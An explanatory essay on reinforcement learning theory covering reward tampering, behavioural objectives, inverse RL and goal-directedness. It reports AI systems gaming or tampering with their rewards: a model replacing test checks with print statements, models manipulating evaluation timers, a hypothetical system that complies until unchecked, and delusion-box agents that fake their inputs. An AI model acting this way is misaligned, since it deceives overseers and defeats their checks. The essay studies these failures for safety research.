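# Behavioural objectives and utility functions over the world: how different policies earn the same reward

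## Reinforcement learning when the reward machinery is part of the world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving a reward, which is a number used to score the results. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Quite different behaviours can earn the same reward, and some earn it by interfering with the equipment that produces the number, so a high reward is not enough to establish what the trained system is aiming at.

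### The loop and the update

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, divides the problem into an agent and an environment. At each time step *t*, the agent receives a description of the environment's state, *S*ₜ, and picks an action, *A*ₜ. One step later it receives a reward, *R*ₜ₊₁, and is in a new state. One of the book's examples is an office robot that collects empty cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. The robot earns +1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

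The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, written π(*a*|*s*): the probability of action *a* in state *s*. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights θ. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on:

*G*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + *R*ₜ₊₂ + … + *R*_T

Some definitions of the return shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Training adjusts the weights to achieve a high expected return, which is the average return over any randomness in the policy and the environment.

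How does the reward change the weights? The methods most common for language models are policy-gradient methods, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives their general shape:

Δθ ∝ Ψₜ ∇θ log πθ(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ)

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. Ψₜ is a score for how well things went, which in the simplest case is the return. A positive score makes the action more likely next time, and a negative score makes it less likely.

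Suppose the can robot's policy has a single weight θ, and with a full battery the robot searches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise waits. At θ = 0, that probability is one half. The robot searches, and the return is 3. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight rises by 0.1 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the probability of searching rises from 0.50 to about 0.54. The return only scales the update, and nothing of it remains in the policy except a slightly different weight.

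The policy never needed the 3 as an input. In the sample code from OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimisation, the function that picks an action takes only the observation. The training loop collects the rewards in a separate list, adds them up when the episode ends, and uses the total to weight the loss. In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer says training is less like giving a dog biscuits than like asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. The essay restates part of Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, which describes reward as chiselling cognition into the network.

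The comparison goes a little too far. A policy need not see its reward, but a designer can include past rewards in the policy's observations, as one reader of Ringer's essay pointed out, though common methods do not. A policy can also carry information about its reward without receiving the number. Sutton and Barto grant that an agent often knows a good deal about how its rewards are produced, and a language model may have been trained on text about the methods its developers use to train it.

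### From an outside reward to an embedded agent

The textbook diagram of reinforcement learning shows reward as an arrow from the environment to the agent. Sutton and Barto count as environment whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily, and they place the computation of reward there because it defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a requirement for setting up the problem properly, not a finding that real machines meet it. Sutton and Barto also say that natural and artificial learners presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies, and a robot that carries the computer that calculates its reward can damage it.

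An embedded agent is one whose own computer, sensors and reward equipment are part of the environment it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the idea in *Embedded Agency* with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Much of the theory describes agents like Alexei. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, as a Cartesian dualist, meaning that it treats its policy as something that no event in the environment can overwrite. According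 to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), single-agent reinforcement learning also usually assumes that the agent is cleanly separated from its environment and interacts with it through well-defined channels.

For reward, the difference comes down to one extra symbol. In the standard problem the reward is a fixed function of the state, *R*ₜ = *R*(*S*ₜ). Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write instead

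*R*ₜ = *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ)

where Θₜ stands for the reward program as it exists at time *t*, after whatever the agent has done to it. There are now two ways to a larger number: change the state so that the present program returns more, or change the program. Their illustration is a small grid of tiles on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but two of the floor tiles hold those signs, and stepping on a tile flips it. The policy with the highest return sets both signs to +1 and then delivers rocks and diamonds alike.

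Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, a simulation platform for studying this problem, add that "reward" means both the measure by which designers judge how well a policy performs the task and the feedback from which the policy learns. In an ordinary simulator, one number can serve as both because no action inside the simulation can affect the feedback. An embedded agent's actions can affect it, so the feedback can stop matching the designers' measure.

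### The reward process, link by link

The can robot, described as hardware, has a reward process with six links.

The state of the task comes first, meaning which cans are on the floor and which are in the bin. The physical positions of the cans carry this information, and the robot is supposed to change them. They can also change in other ways, for example if a colleague tidies up, or if the robot tips out the bin and collects the same cans again.

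The next part is the sensors, such as a camera over the bin. A chip in the camera converts light into voltages, which become bits. Dirt on the lens, a loose cable, or a photograph of cans taped in front of the camera can change the result. It is hard to say exactly which changes are illegitimate, because a robot turning its camera also changes what it records, and that is acceptable. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it pushes the relation between the task and the sensor data outside the range the designers intended.

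The bits go to the reward program. For the robot, this might be a few lines of code that count cans. In language-model training, it is often a second neural network, called a reward model, which people have trained on human judgements and which scores each answer. Code sits on a disk and runs in memory, so a programmer's mistake, a software update or any process with permission to write to the file can change it. A learned reward program can also be changed by influencing the people whose judgements shape it. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games, which makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy and so raises the ratings.

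The program writes its result to the reward register, a location in memory where electrical charge stands for a number. A hardware fault or any other program with access can change that charge. REALab represents the register as two blocks that the agent can bump into in the simulated room, and the stored reward is the distance between them along one axis. If the agent pushes the block that the reward program moves, the error lasts until the next reward arrives. If it pushes the other block, which serves as the reference point, every later reading is wrong.

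The learning algorithm then reads the register and computes the update. If the 3 in the toy calculation above were 300, the weight would jump to 15 and the probability of searching would rise from one half to more than 0.999999 in a single step. The arithmetic is the same whether three hundred cans, an electrical fault or the robot's own gripper put the number there. The algorithm is also code on a computer, so changing its step size or flipping a sign would change what the robot learns without changing the reward.

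The chain ends with the new weights, a file that the robot loads before its next shift. Whoever can overwrite that file can install any policy without going through the reward.

How much of this chain a policy can change depends on the setup. A language model that only writes text for a reward model to score can directly change very little of it, while a coding agent with command-line access to the machine that holds its tests can change much more. Everitt and colleagues analyse only agents that learn while acting in the same environment that computes their rewards. They expect many of the results to carry over in some form to training on previously collected data, but leave the details open.

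### Two optimisers

This picture contains two kinds of optimiser, which Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes. A selection process tries many candidates, gets feedback on each and keeps the best; only the final choice matters. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, has one run and cannot go back to try another path, so every correction matters.

People often use selection to design controllers, as in reinforcement learning. The training algorithm searches for a policy with a high return by making small changes to the weights, and the policy, once running, steers the world along a single path. Demski concedes that the line between selection and control blurs, since a chess program searches through thousands of moves to play one game well. The distinction still matters because a policy selected for its high return need not pursue high return,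 just as a thermostat that a landlord chose for its low price still regulates temperature.

### Tampering, wireheading and gaming

Specification gaming means scoring well through an unintended solution without tampering with the reward process. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and still lose the game. The program really captures the pieces and counts them correctly, but the designers rewarded captures instead of winning.

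Reward tampering means getting more reward by changing the reward process itself, either the reward program and its output or the data the program receives. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model had write access to the function that tested its code. The model replaced the checks with print statements, so that any solution would pass. The experimenters gave it this access deliberately so that they could observe tampering, and they do not present it as normal practice.

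Wireheading is the older word for an agent taking direct control of its reward. The word alludes to 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains. The rats pressed a button that delivered the current and, as Everitt and colleagues recount, forgot to eat and sleep.

Authors disagree about how broadly to use the word "wireheading". In *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, the AI researcher Leo Gao reserves it for tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* applies it to any agent that intervenes in the provision of its reward.

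| What the agent changes | Everitt and colleagues | Gao |
|---|---|---|
| The task's state only | Gaming | Specification gaming, or reward hacking |
| The data fed to the reward program | Input tampering | Input tampering |
| The reward program | Reward function tampering | Reward function tampering |
| The program's output, as stored in the register | Reward function tampering | Wireheading |

The term "reward hacking" is looser still. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses it for both exploiting flawed tests and manipulating the system that runs them. Its examples include reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of models exploiting visible tests, using cached answers and manipulating an evaluation's timer. On the definitions above, writing a program to satisfy only the visible tests is gaming, while interfering with the timer is tampering because the timer is one of the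 sensors.

These boundaries depend on the designers as well as on the physics. Everitt and colleagues point out that a standard decision problem doesn't mark any part of the environment as "the reward program", so the designers must specify which tiles, files or blocks play that role and what the agent may do to them. They also treat input tampering as a kind of gaming, because in both cases the program runs as written.

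The learning algorithm doesn't distinguish between these cases. Suppose four attempts at a coding task earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. In the simplest form of the update, as Lambert codes it, the algorithm subtracts the batch average of 0.5 from each reward, so each success scores +0.5 and each failure −0.5. If one success solved the problem and the other rewrote the test, the update makes both more likely. Suppose further training produces three policies with the same return: one reliably solves the problems, another reliably rewrites the tests, and a third overwrites the register. The question is then what each policy is optimising.

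## What a behavioural objective is and how far behaviour fixes it

An engineer could try to find out what each of the three coding policies is optimising by looking inside its network for something that works like a goal, or by watching what the policy does and asking which goal fits best. The goal found the second way is a behavioural objective, though behaviour constrains it less than one might expect.

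### Base, mesa and behavioural

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They begin with a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that would keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A system's outward behaviour doesn't establish whether it does this, because the definition concerns its internal workings.

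Training could produce a network that searches in this way. The network and the training algorithm would then each have an objective. The base objective is the criterion the training algorithm uses to select between policies, which in reinforcement learning is usually expected return. The mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses to choose its own outputs. (*Mesa* is Greek for "below", the opposite of *meta*.) Programmers specify only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that scored well.

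Informally, a system's behavioural objective is the objective that its behaviour appears to optimise. Any system can have one, whether or not it searches. Hubinger and colleagues also give what they call a more formal version, the objective that "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour.

This version comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind research agenda that used it to describe a training failure called the reward-result gap. The gap is the difference between the reward model that engineers give an agent and the reward function that the agent seems to be optimising, judging by its policy. It can open even when the reward model is exactly right, for instance because the agent explored too little or because training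 stalled on bad settings.

Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one can always write down an objective that assigns 1 if the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. The cap scores perfectly on this objective in every situation, but knowing that is not useful. They refer to a similar construction by Leike and colleagues, who wanted to show that a reward function for good behaviour exists. Their function rewards the agent if and only if its history belongs to the set of acceptable histories. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimiser to have a more meaningful behavioural objective than a bottle cap, because its internal search consistently optimises its outputs in one direction.

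The paper's other example is a maze in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In all the training mazes the doors happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the trained agent might go to a door or to a red object. The base objective is "reach a door" in either case. The mesa-objective, if the agent has one, is whatever its internal search uses to score options.

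The behavioural objective depends on which mazes the observer counts. If only the training mazes count, both descriptions fit perfectly. If a maze with a blue door and a red chair also counts, at least one fails. The definition doesn't specify which mazes to count, and this omission causes much of the trouble with it.

### Working backwards from behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addresses how to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Its first result describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always has more than one member, and a small version of the can robot shows why.

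Suppose the battery is either high or low and every action has a certain outcome. An observer sees the robot search whenever the battery is high and recharge whenever it is low. Here are three reward functions that the robot might be maximising:

| Battery | Action | Next battery | Can reward | Zero reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | Low | +1 | 0 | −9 |
| High | Wait | High | 0 | 0 | −1 |
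| Low | Recharge | High | 0 | 0 | +9 |
| Low | Search | High, after a rescue | −3 | 0 | +6 |

Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Under the can reward, a robot that starts with a high battery and follows the observed policy earns 1 on every second step, for a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26. If it waits one step before starting, its return falls to 0.9 times that, or 4.74. If it searches on a low battery, it loses 3 compared with recharging. The observed policy is therefore the best one for the can reward.

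The observed policy is also optimal for the zero reward, under which every policy earns 0. A robot that waited forever would be optimal too. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an explainer on inverse reinforcement learning, calls such solutions silly, but they do satisfy the definition. Early algorithms avoided them by choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The researcher's choice of this rule, rather than the robot's behaviour, excludes the zero reward.

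The shaped reward is more troubling because it looks like a real preference. At face value, it describes a robot that loves recharging and hates picking up cans. It comes from the can reward by a recipe that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied as a way to speed up learning without changing what the agent ends up doing:

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

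Here *s* is the old state, *s*′ is the new one and γ is the discount factor, which is 0.9 here. Φ, the potential, can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The table uses Φ = 10 for a high battery and Φ = 0 for a low one.

Along any run, the additions cancel except for the potential of the starting state, because each step adds the discounted potential of the state it leads to and the next step subtracts the same amount. Every policy that begins with a high battery therefore loses exactly 10. The observed policy's return falls from 5.26 to −4.74 and the return from first waiting one step falls from 4.74 to −5.26, so their order is unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, this is the only kind of change that is safe without further knowledge of the environment.

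Some researchers have responded by reformulating the problem so that the algorithm estimates the whole set of rewards compatible with the behaviour and leaves the choice between them for later. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli describe this recent approach in *Offline Inverse RL*.

### How much each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how large that set is for different kinds of evidence. They group reward functions that would produce identical data, since no amount of that data can separate them. They then ask whether the members of a group also agree on whatever the researcher wants to compute. If they do, the ambiguity is harmless for that purpose. These are their results for policies and recorded runs, assuming unlimited data:

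| What the observer has | What stays open about the reward |
|---|---|
| The full policy of an agent that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible outcomes of the same action |
| Recorded runs of that agent | The same, plus any reward at all on steps it can never reach |
| The full set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
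| Recorded runs of an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states it visits, with nearly free choice elsewhere |

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward than a perfect one. A perfect can-collecting robot always searches when its battery is high, whether waiting would earn it slightly less reward or much less. A robot that sometimes errs will wait more often when the difference is small, so an observer who knows how noisy its choices are can work out the difference from how often it waits.

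Moving reward between outcomes can leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose a robot finds a can in half of its searches. A reward of 2 for finding a can and 0 for finding nothing averages 1 per search, and so does a reward of 0 for a can and 2 for nothing. The robot would behave identically under both, so we could never tell by watching it in this office whether it is trying to find cans or to find nothing.

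Suppose someone then leaves more cans lying around, so that nine searches in ten succeed. The first reward now averages 1.8 per search and the second 0.2, and the best policies for the two may differ. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's odds differ from the old ones, the old evidence is compatible with any average reward. The proof requires that reward can vary with the outcome of an action, as many real rewards do. But if the learned reward is only used to compute an optimal policy in the original environment, most of the ambiguity does no harm.

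Watching the agent in more environments helps to identify its reward, to an extent. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that balance earning reward against keeping their behaviour random. They showed that observing such an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to an added constant.

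### Dropping the assumption of competence

All of these results assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or that it falls short in a way the observer already understands. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. The paper is about human preferences, but its mathematics applies to any policy. It describes an agent as a pair made up of a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair explains a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

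Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. They give three empty explanations of this kind, which fit every policy. Applied to the can robot, the first is that it wants nothing and simply runs a fixed routine, the second is that it wants to do exactly what it does, and the third is that it wants the opposite and always picks the worst available action. The second gives the robot the same kind of objective as the bottle cap.

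Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that explains a policy contains enough information to reconstruct it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The empty explanations add only a line or two to the policy, so they come close to that minimum. A sensible account, with real tastes and real biases, has to separate the two, which takes more code. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner in any sensible account also gives an opposite account of nearly the same length. The argument is not conclusive, because program length depends on the programming language. One could contrive a language in which the sensible account came out shortest, though nobody would choose such a language without already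 knowing the answer.

Although more observation helped Cao and colleagues, it doesn't necessarily help here. An observer who makes no assumption about the agent's competence can explain any new behaviour by adjusting the planner.

How much this matters depends on what the observer wants the reward function for. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the complete policy and can therefore already predict every action. Their rival explanations all predict the same actions, but they lead to different results when someone takes the reward function out of the pair and maximises it, for example by building a second robot to give the first one what it wants. The error could then be at least half as bad as the worst possible. This matters much less to an engineer who only wants to know what the first robot will do next.

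### Objections to the definition

Readers of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues raised some of these problems in an online discussion. One complained that "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" is nowhere near a formal definition. This reader asked whether it assumes that the agent is optimal or allows for biases, what counts as the set of possible actions, and what breaks a tie between rewards that fit the training data equally well. A co-author agreed completely and said that they hadn't meant to write "more formally".

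That was the right answer. The can robot's zero and shaped rewards fit its behaviour equally well, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows how much the inferred objective depends on what we assume about biases. It also depends on what we count as an action. "Search" is one action in the table but several thousand small ones to an engineer watching the motors, and a robot that looks sensible at one level may look clumsy at the other. The informal definition is still usable, provided that whoever uses it specifies what it leaves open for the case at hand.

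Another reader doubted that the difference between behavioural and mesa-objectives matters in practice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we may treat a system as having goals whenever doing so helps to predict it. On that view, a tree tries to soak up sunlight, whether or not anything inside it searches through options. The reader's example from machine learning was the deep Q-network, a game-playing network that estimates the future score from each available action. It behaves as though it were maximising the score, and this description may still predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A mesa-objective can be a poor guide to behaviour in the same situations, because if an agent plans with a learned model of the world and the model is wrong about a new place, its actions there won't serve the objective it is planning for.

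The reply was that every description of a system as pursuing a goal fails somewhere, and that knowing the system's mechanism helps us find where. If a network chooses its actions by evaluating some quantity, we should expect the description to fail where the evaluation is wrong or disconnected from the rest of the system. If we infer the goal from behaviour alone, we don't have this information. The same writer also wasn't sure that a deep Q-network counts as a non-searcher, since it compares its estimates and picks the highest.

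Suppose a system pursues paperclips but acts as its developers wish until they stop checking. A third reader thought that in this case, at least, the behavioural and mesa-objectives clearly differ. The author was less sure, because playing along and then defecting is itself behaviour that maximises paperclips. Both have a point, because the answer depends on which situations the observer counts. The two objectives agree if the observer includes the situations in which the system defects, but differ if the observer includes only the earlier ones, which developers can usually see.

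### Measuring goal-directedness

One can ask how well a particular goal predicts a policy, rather than which goal the policy has. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

They illustrate it with a mouse. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse, which can tell where it is, moves towards it 80% of the time. Take as a candidate goal a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse with this goal might be skilled or clumsy, so the method considers every level of success that a mouse could reach. For each level, it constructs the policy that achieves exactly that much and is otherwise as random as possible. It then picks whichever of these policies, *m*, best predicts the real mouse, and compares the prediction with a blind guess among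 the *n* available actions:

MEG = max over *m* of E[log *m*(*a*|*s*)] − log(1/*n*)

The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the best predictor gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, while a predictor that gives each direction a probability of 0.5 gets log 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that wandered at random would score 0, as would one whose movements made no difference to whether it got any cheese. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69. One that always ran away from it would get the same score, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. For policies that make several decisions, the measure adds up the differences for each decision.

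MacDermott and colleagues concede that every deterministic policy is as goal-directed as possible towards its own actions. They avoid the bottle cap problem by choosing which variables the goal may refer to and leaving the actions out. A goal about where the cheese ends up can then be tested, because it can fail to predict what the mouse does, while a goal of doing whatever the mouse does would fit any behaviour.

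When the goal is unknown, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the policy's behaviour. The team tried this on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where the agent is rewarded for reaching a goal area and wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. They enlarged the goal area from one square to four and measured the best policy for each version. As the task got easier, the true reward function explained the policy less well, because more policies would have done well on it. A utility function that rewarded only the nearest goal squares explained the behaviour better, because the policy went to those squares. A policy can therefore be optimal for the reward its designers wrote even though its behaviour suggests a narrower aim.

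One theorem about goal-directedness applies directly to reward. If a policy can affect one variable only through another, it appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable. Suppose a can-collecting robot can change its reward register only by moving cans. However long we watch it, its behaviour will be at least as good evidence that its goal is cans in the bin as that its goal is a high number in the register. Its behaviour could favour the second explanation only if the robot had another way to change the register.

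MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their measure. Calculating it requires being able to run other policies in the environment, and may be impractical for large systems. A low score may only mean that nobody included the variable that the policy's goal depends on. The score also describes a policy's behaviour only in the situations it encounters, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first steps lead them to different places. They suggest that studying how a system responds to interventions might distinguish its true goals from goals that merely happen to fit its behaviour.

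### What followed

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think the difficulties are more fundamental. If the grid contains no cheese, wandering about looks the same as searching for cheese. The measure gives 0 here, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. When two mice watch each other, each one's decisions depend on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Their most important objection is that one can always add another condition to a goal, and ordinary behaviour will rarely show whether it belongs there. For example, the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow.

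They conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective property and that the measures capture only how well a formal model fits a system. This seems right but less damaging than they suggest, because people can test how well a stated model fits a system in a stated setting, and can be wrong about it. Their argument does rule out talking about *the* goal of a policy without specifying a model and a setting.

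Another problem is that a system can look indifferent to a goal when it only lacks the ability to achieve it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures a language model's separate abilities, estimates from them how well the model could do on a task that combines them, and compares that estimate with its actual performance. Most of the models in the study were not fully goal-directed, in that they didn't make full use of the abilities they had.

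Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's behaviour and also examined its internal representations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square on grids of various sizes. It did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as one would expect. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. In these tests, "get to the goal square" described the model's behaviour well.

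Then they added keys to the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key. Someone who had seen the model only on the ordinary grids would have had no reason to predict any of this.

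Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves mostly agreed with that map. This helps to distinguish a model that has lost track of the goal from one that is heading elsewhere. The researchers doubt that behaviour alone could ever be enough to identify the goals of such agents. They note that it could in principle be enough for an agent that maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly, if the experimenter can design its environments, but language models are unlikely to meet those conditions.

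### A prediction with a stated range

The most defensible way to attribute a behavioural objective to a policy is as a prediction that, across a stated range of situations, the policy will act to bring about a certain outcome as far as its abilities allow. The range should include interventions, in which someone changes one thing and leaves the rest alone, for example by painting the doors blue or taking away the lock but not the key. Without interventions, the prediction covers little beyond what the observer has already seen.

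On this reading, many of the ambiguities no longer matter. The can reward and its shaped version are interchangeable, because they predict the same best actions however the office changes, as long as the discount factor stays the same. The zero reward predicts nothing, since every action is optimal under it. The bottle cap's objective is useless because working out what it predicts in a new situation requires already knowing what the system will do there. Rewarding cans and rewarding their absence are equivalent while half of all searches succeed, but they make different predictions once someone changes the number of cans.

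Similarly, someone who says that a coding policy is optimising for solved problems is predicting, among other things, what it will do when it can edit the tests and when it cannot. If the tests become read-only, a policy that has only ever rewritten them might fail, look for another way to tamper with the reward process, or start solving the problems. Each response would support a different account of what it was optimising for.

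## Utility functions over the world and over the agent's inputs

A coding policy could be optimising for solving problems or for the scores it gets for solving them. A utility function can describe either objective. It assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The objectives differ in whether the outcome is the code that the policy writes or a signal that a machine receives.

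### What each function takes as its argument

A utility function over the world takes as its input a whole world history, *w*, which is everything that ever happens, including events the agent never observes. One example is the number of trees standing in a certain forest in the year 2100.

A utility function over observation histories depends only on the inputs the agent receives, *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*_T. A forestry drone might score its camera images by how many trees they show. Theorists often include the agent's actions too and call the combined sequence an interaction history, *h* = *a*₁*o*₁*a*₂*o*₂…*a*_T*o*_T.

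A sum of received rewards, such as the return, uses only one number from each input. In much of the theory, each observation includes the agent's reward. When it doesn't, the sum depends on the rewards that reach the learning algorithm.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, maximises a sum of this kind in which later rewards count for less. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI to utility functions over interaction histories, with the reward sum as a special case. Some hypotheses that AIXI considers predict inputs up to a certain moment and then nothing, which one can interpret as a chance that the agent dies. A reward sum implicitly counts everything after that moment as zero. In one of their examples, an agent can choose a safe action that earns 1 or a risky action that earns 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before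 the reward arrives. If the rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If all the available rewards were negative, the reward sum would favour dying early. A designer who writes a general utility function over histories must decide explicitly how much a history that stops is worth.

### Rewriting inputs as facts about the world

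For an embedded agent, an input is a physical event: light hits a sensor, a voltage changes, charge settles in a memory cell. A complete world history contains all of these events. Let *I*(*w*) be the record of inputs that the agent receives in world history *w*. Any utility function over inputs, *u*, then has an exact equivalent over the world:

*U*(*w*) = *u*(*I*(*w*))

A sum of rewards can also be written as a utility function over the world. The equivalent function is the sum of the values the reward register holds each time the learning algorithm reads it. Maximising reward then means bringing about a certain state of some hardware, much as maximising trees means bringing about a certain state of a forest. Leo Gao's claim that no policy can care about reward as such starts from this observation.

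The rewriting depends on the agent being embedded in the world that *w* describes. Alexei, the video-game player in Demski and Garrabrant's paper, sees the game on a screen. If a world history covers only events inside the game, it leaves out the light reaching Alexei's eyes, so *I*(*w*) is undefined. Someone also has to decide which physical events count as the agent's inputs, for instance after an engineer replaces the memory chip.

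A utility function over the world often can't be rewritten as a function of the agent's inputs. Suppose a drone photographs only the northern half of a forest. In one world history, 10,000 trees are standing in 2100. In another, loggers have cut down 4,000 trees in the southern half, but the drone receives the same images. A function of the images must give both histories the same value, even though the number of trees differs. So no utility function over inputs can equal the number of trees, or any other quantity that can change while the inputs stay the same.

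One might object that this makes no practical difference, since the drone can act only on the evidence it has. There is something to this. From its beliefs, the drone can calculate the expected number of trees given its history:

*û*(*h*) = Σ_w *P*(*w*|*h*) *U*(*w*)

This is a function of the interaction history, and as long as the beliefs stay fixed, it ranks plans in the same order as the expected number of trees. But it is unusual because it depends on the drone's actions and beliefs as well as its observations. The actions matter because an image full of trees is good evidence of trees if the drone has just flown over the forest, and poor evidence if it has just taped a photograph to its lens. If the beliefs are wrong, the drone can maximise *û* while the real forest shrinks.

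### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered what very capable agents would do if they could control their own inputs. They divided the environment into an inner environment, where ordinary events happen, and a "delusion box" that every observation passes through on its way to the agent. At each step the agent takes an ordinary action and also sends the box a program, *d*. If the inner environment produces the observation *o*ᵉ, the agent receives

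*o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ)

At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be confident enough of the box's existence for their arguments to hold. They compare four agents modelled on AIXI, which differ only in their utility functions and how they weigh the future.

The reward-seeking agent's utility at each step is the reward it receives, a number between 0 and 1. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and *r̄* the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Not using it is worth at most *p**r̄* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

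*p* > 1/(2 − *r̄*)

An agent that expects an average of 0.5 from honest work uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. At an average of 0.9, the threshold is 91%.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. It can program the box to produce the shortest series of observations that would count as success. Suppose this series takes three steps and actually reaching the goal takes ten. The agent then prefers the box when *p* exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128.

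The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. The inner environment may be complicated, and the agent would make mistakes while learning to predict it. A box that always emits the same signal is easy to predict, so the agent replaces its real observations with the box's signal.

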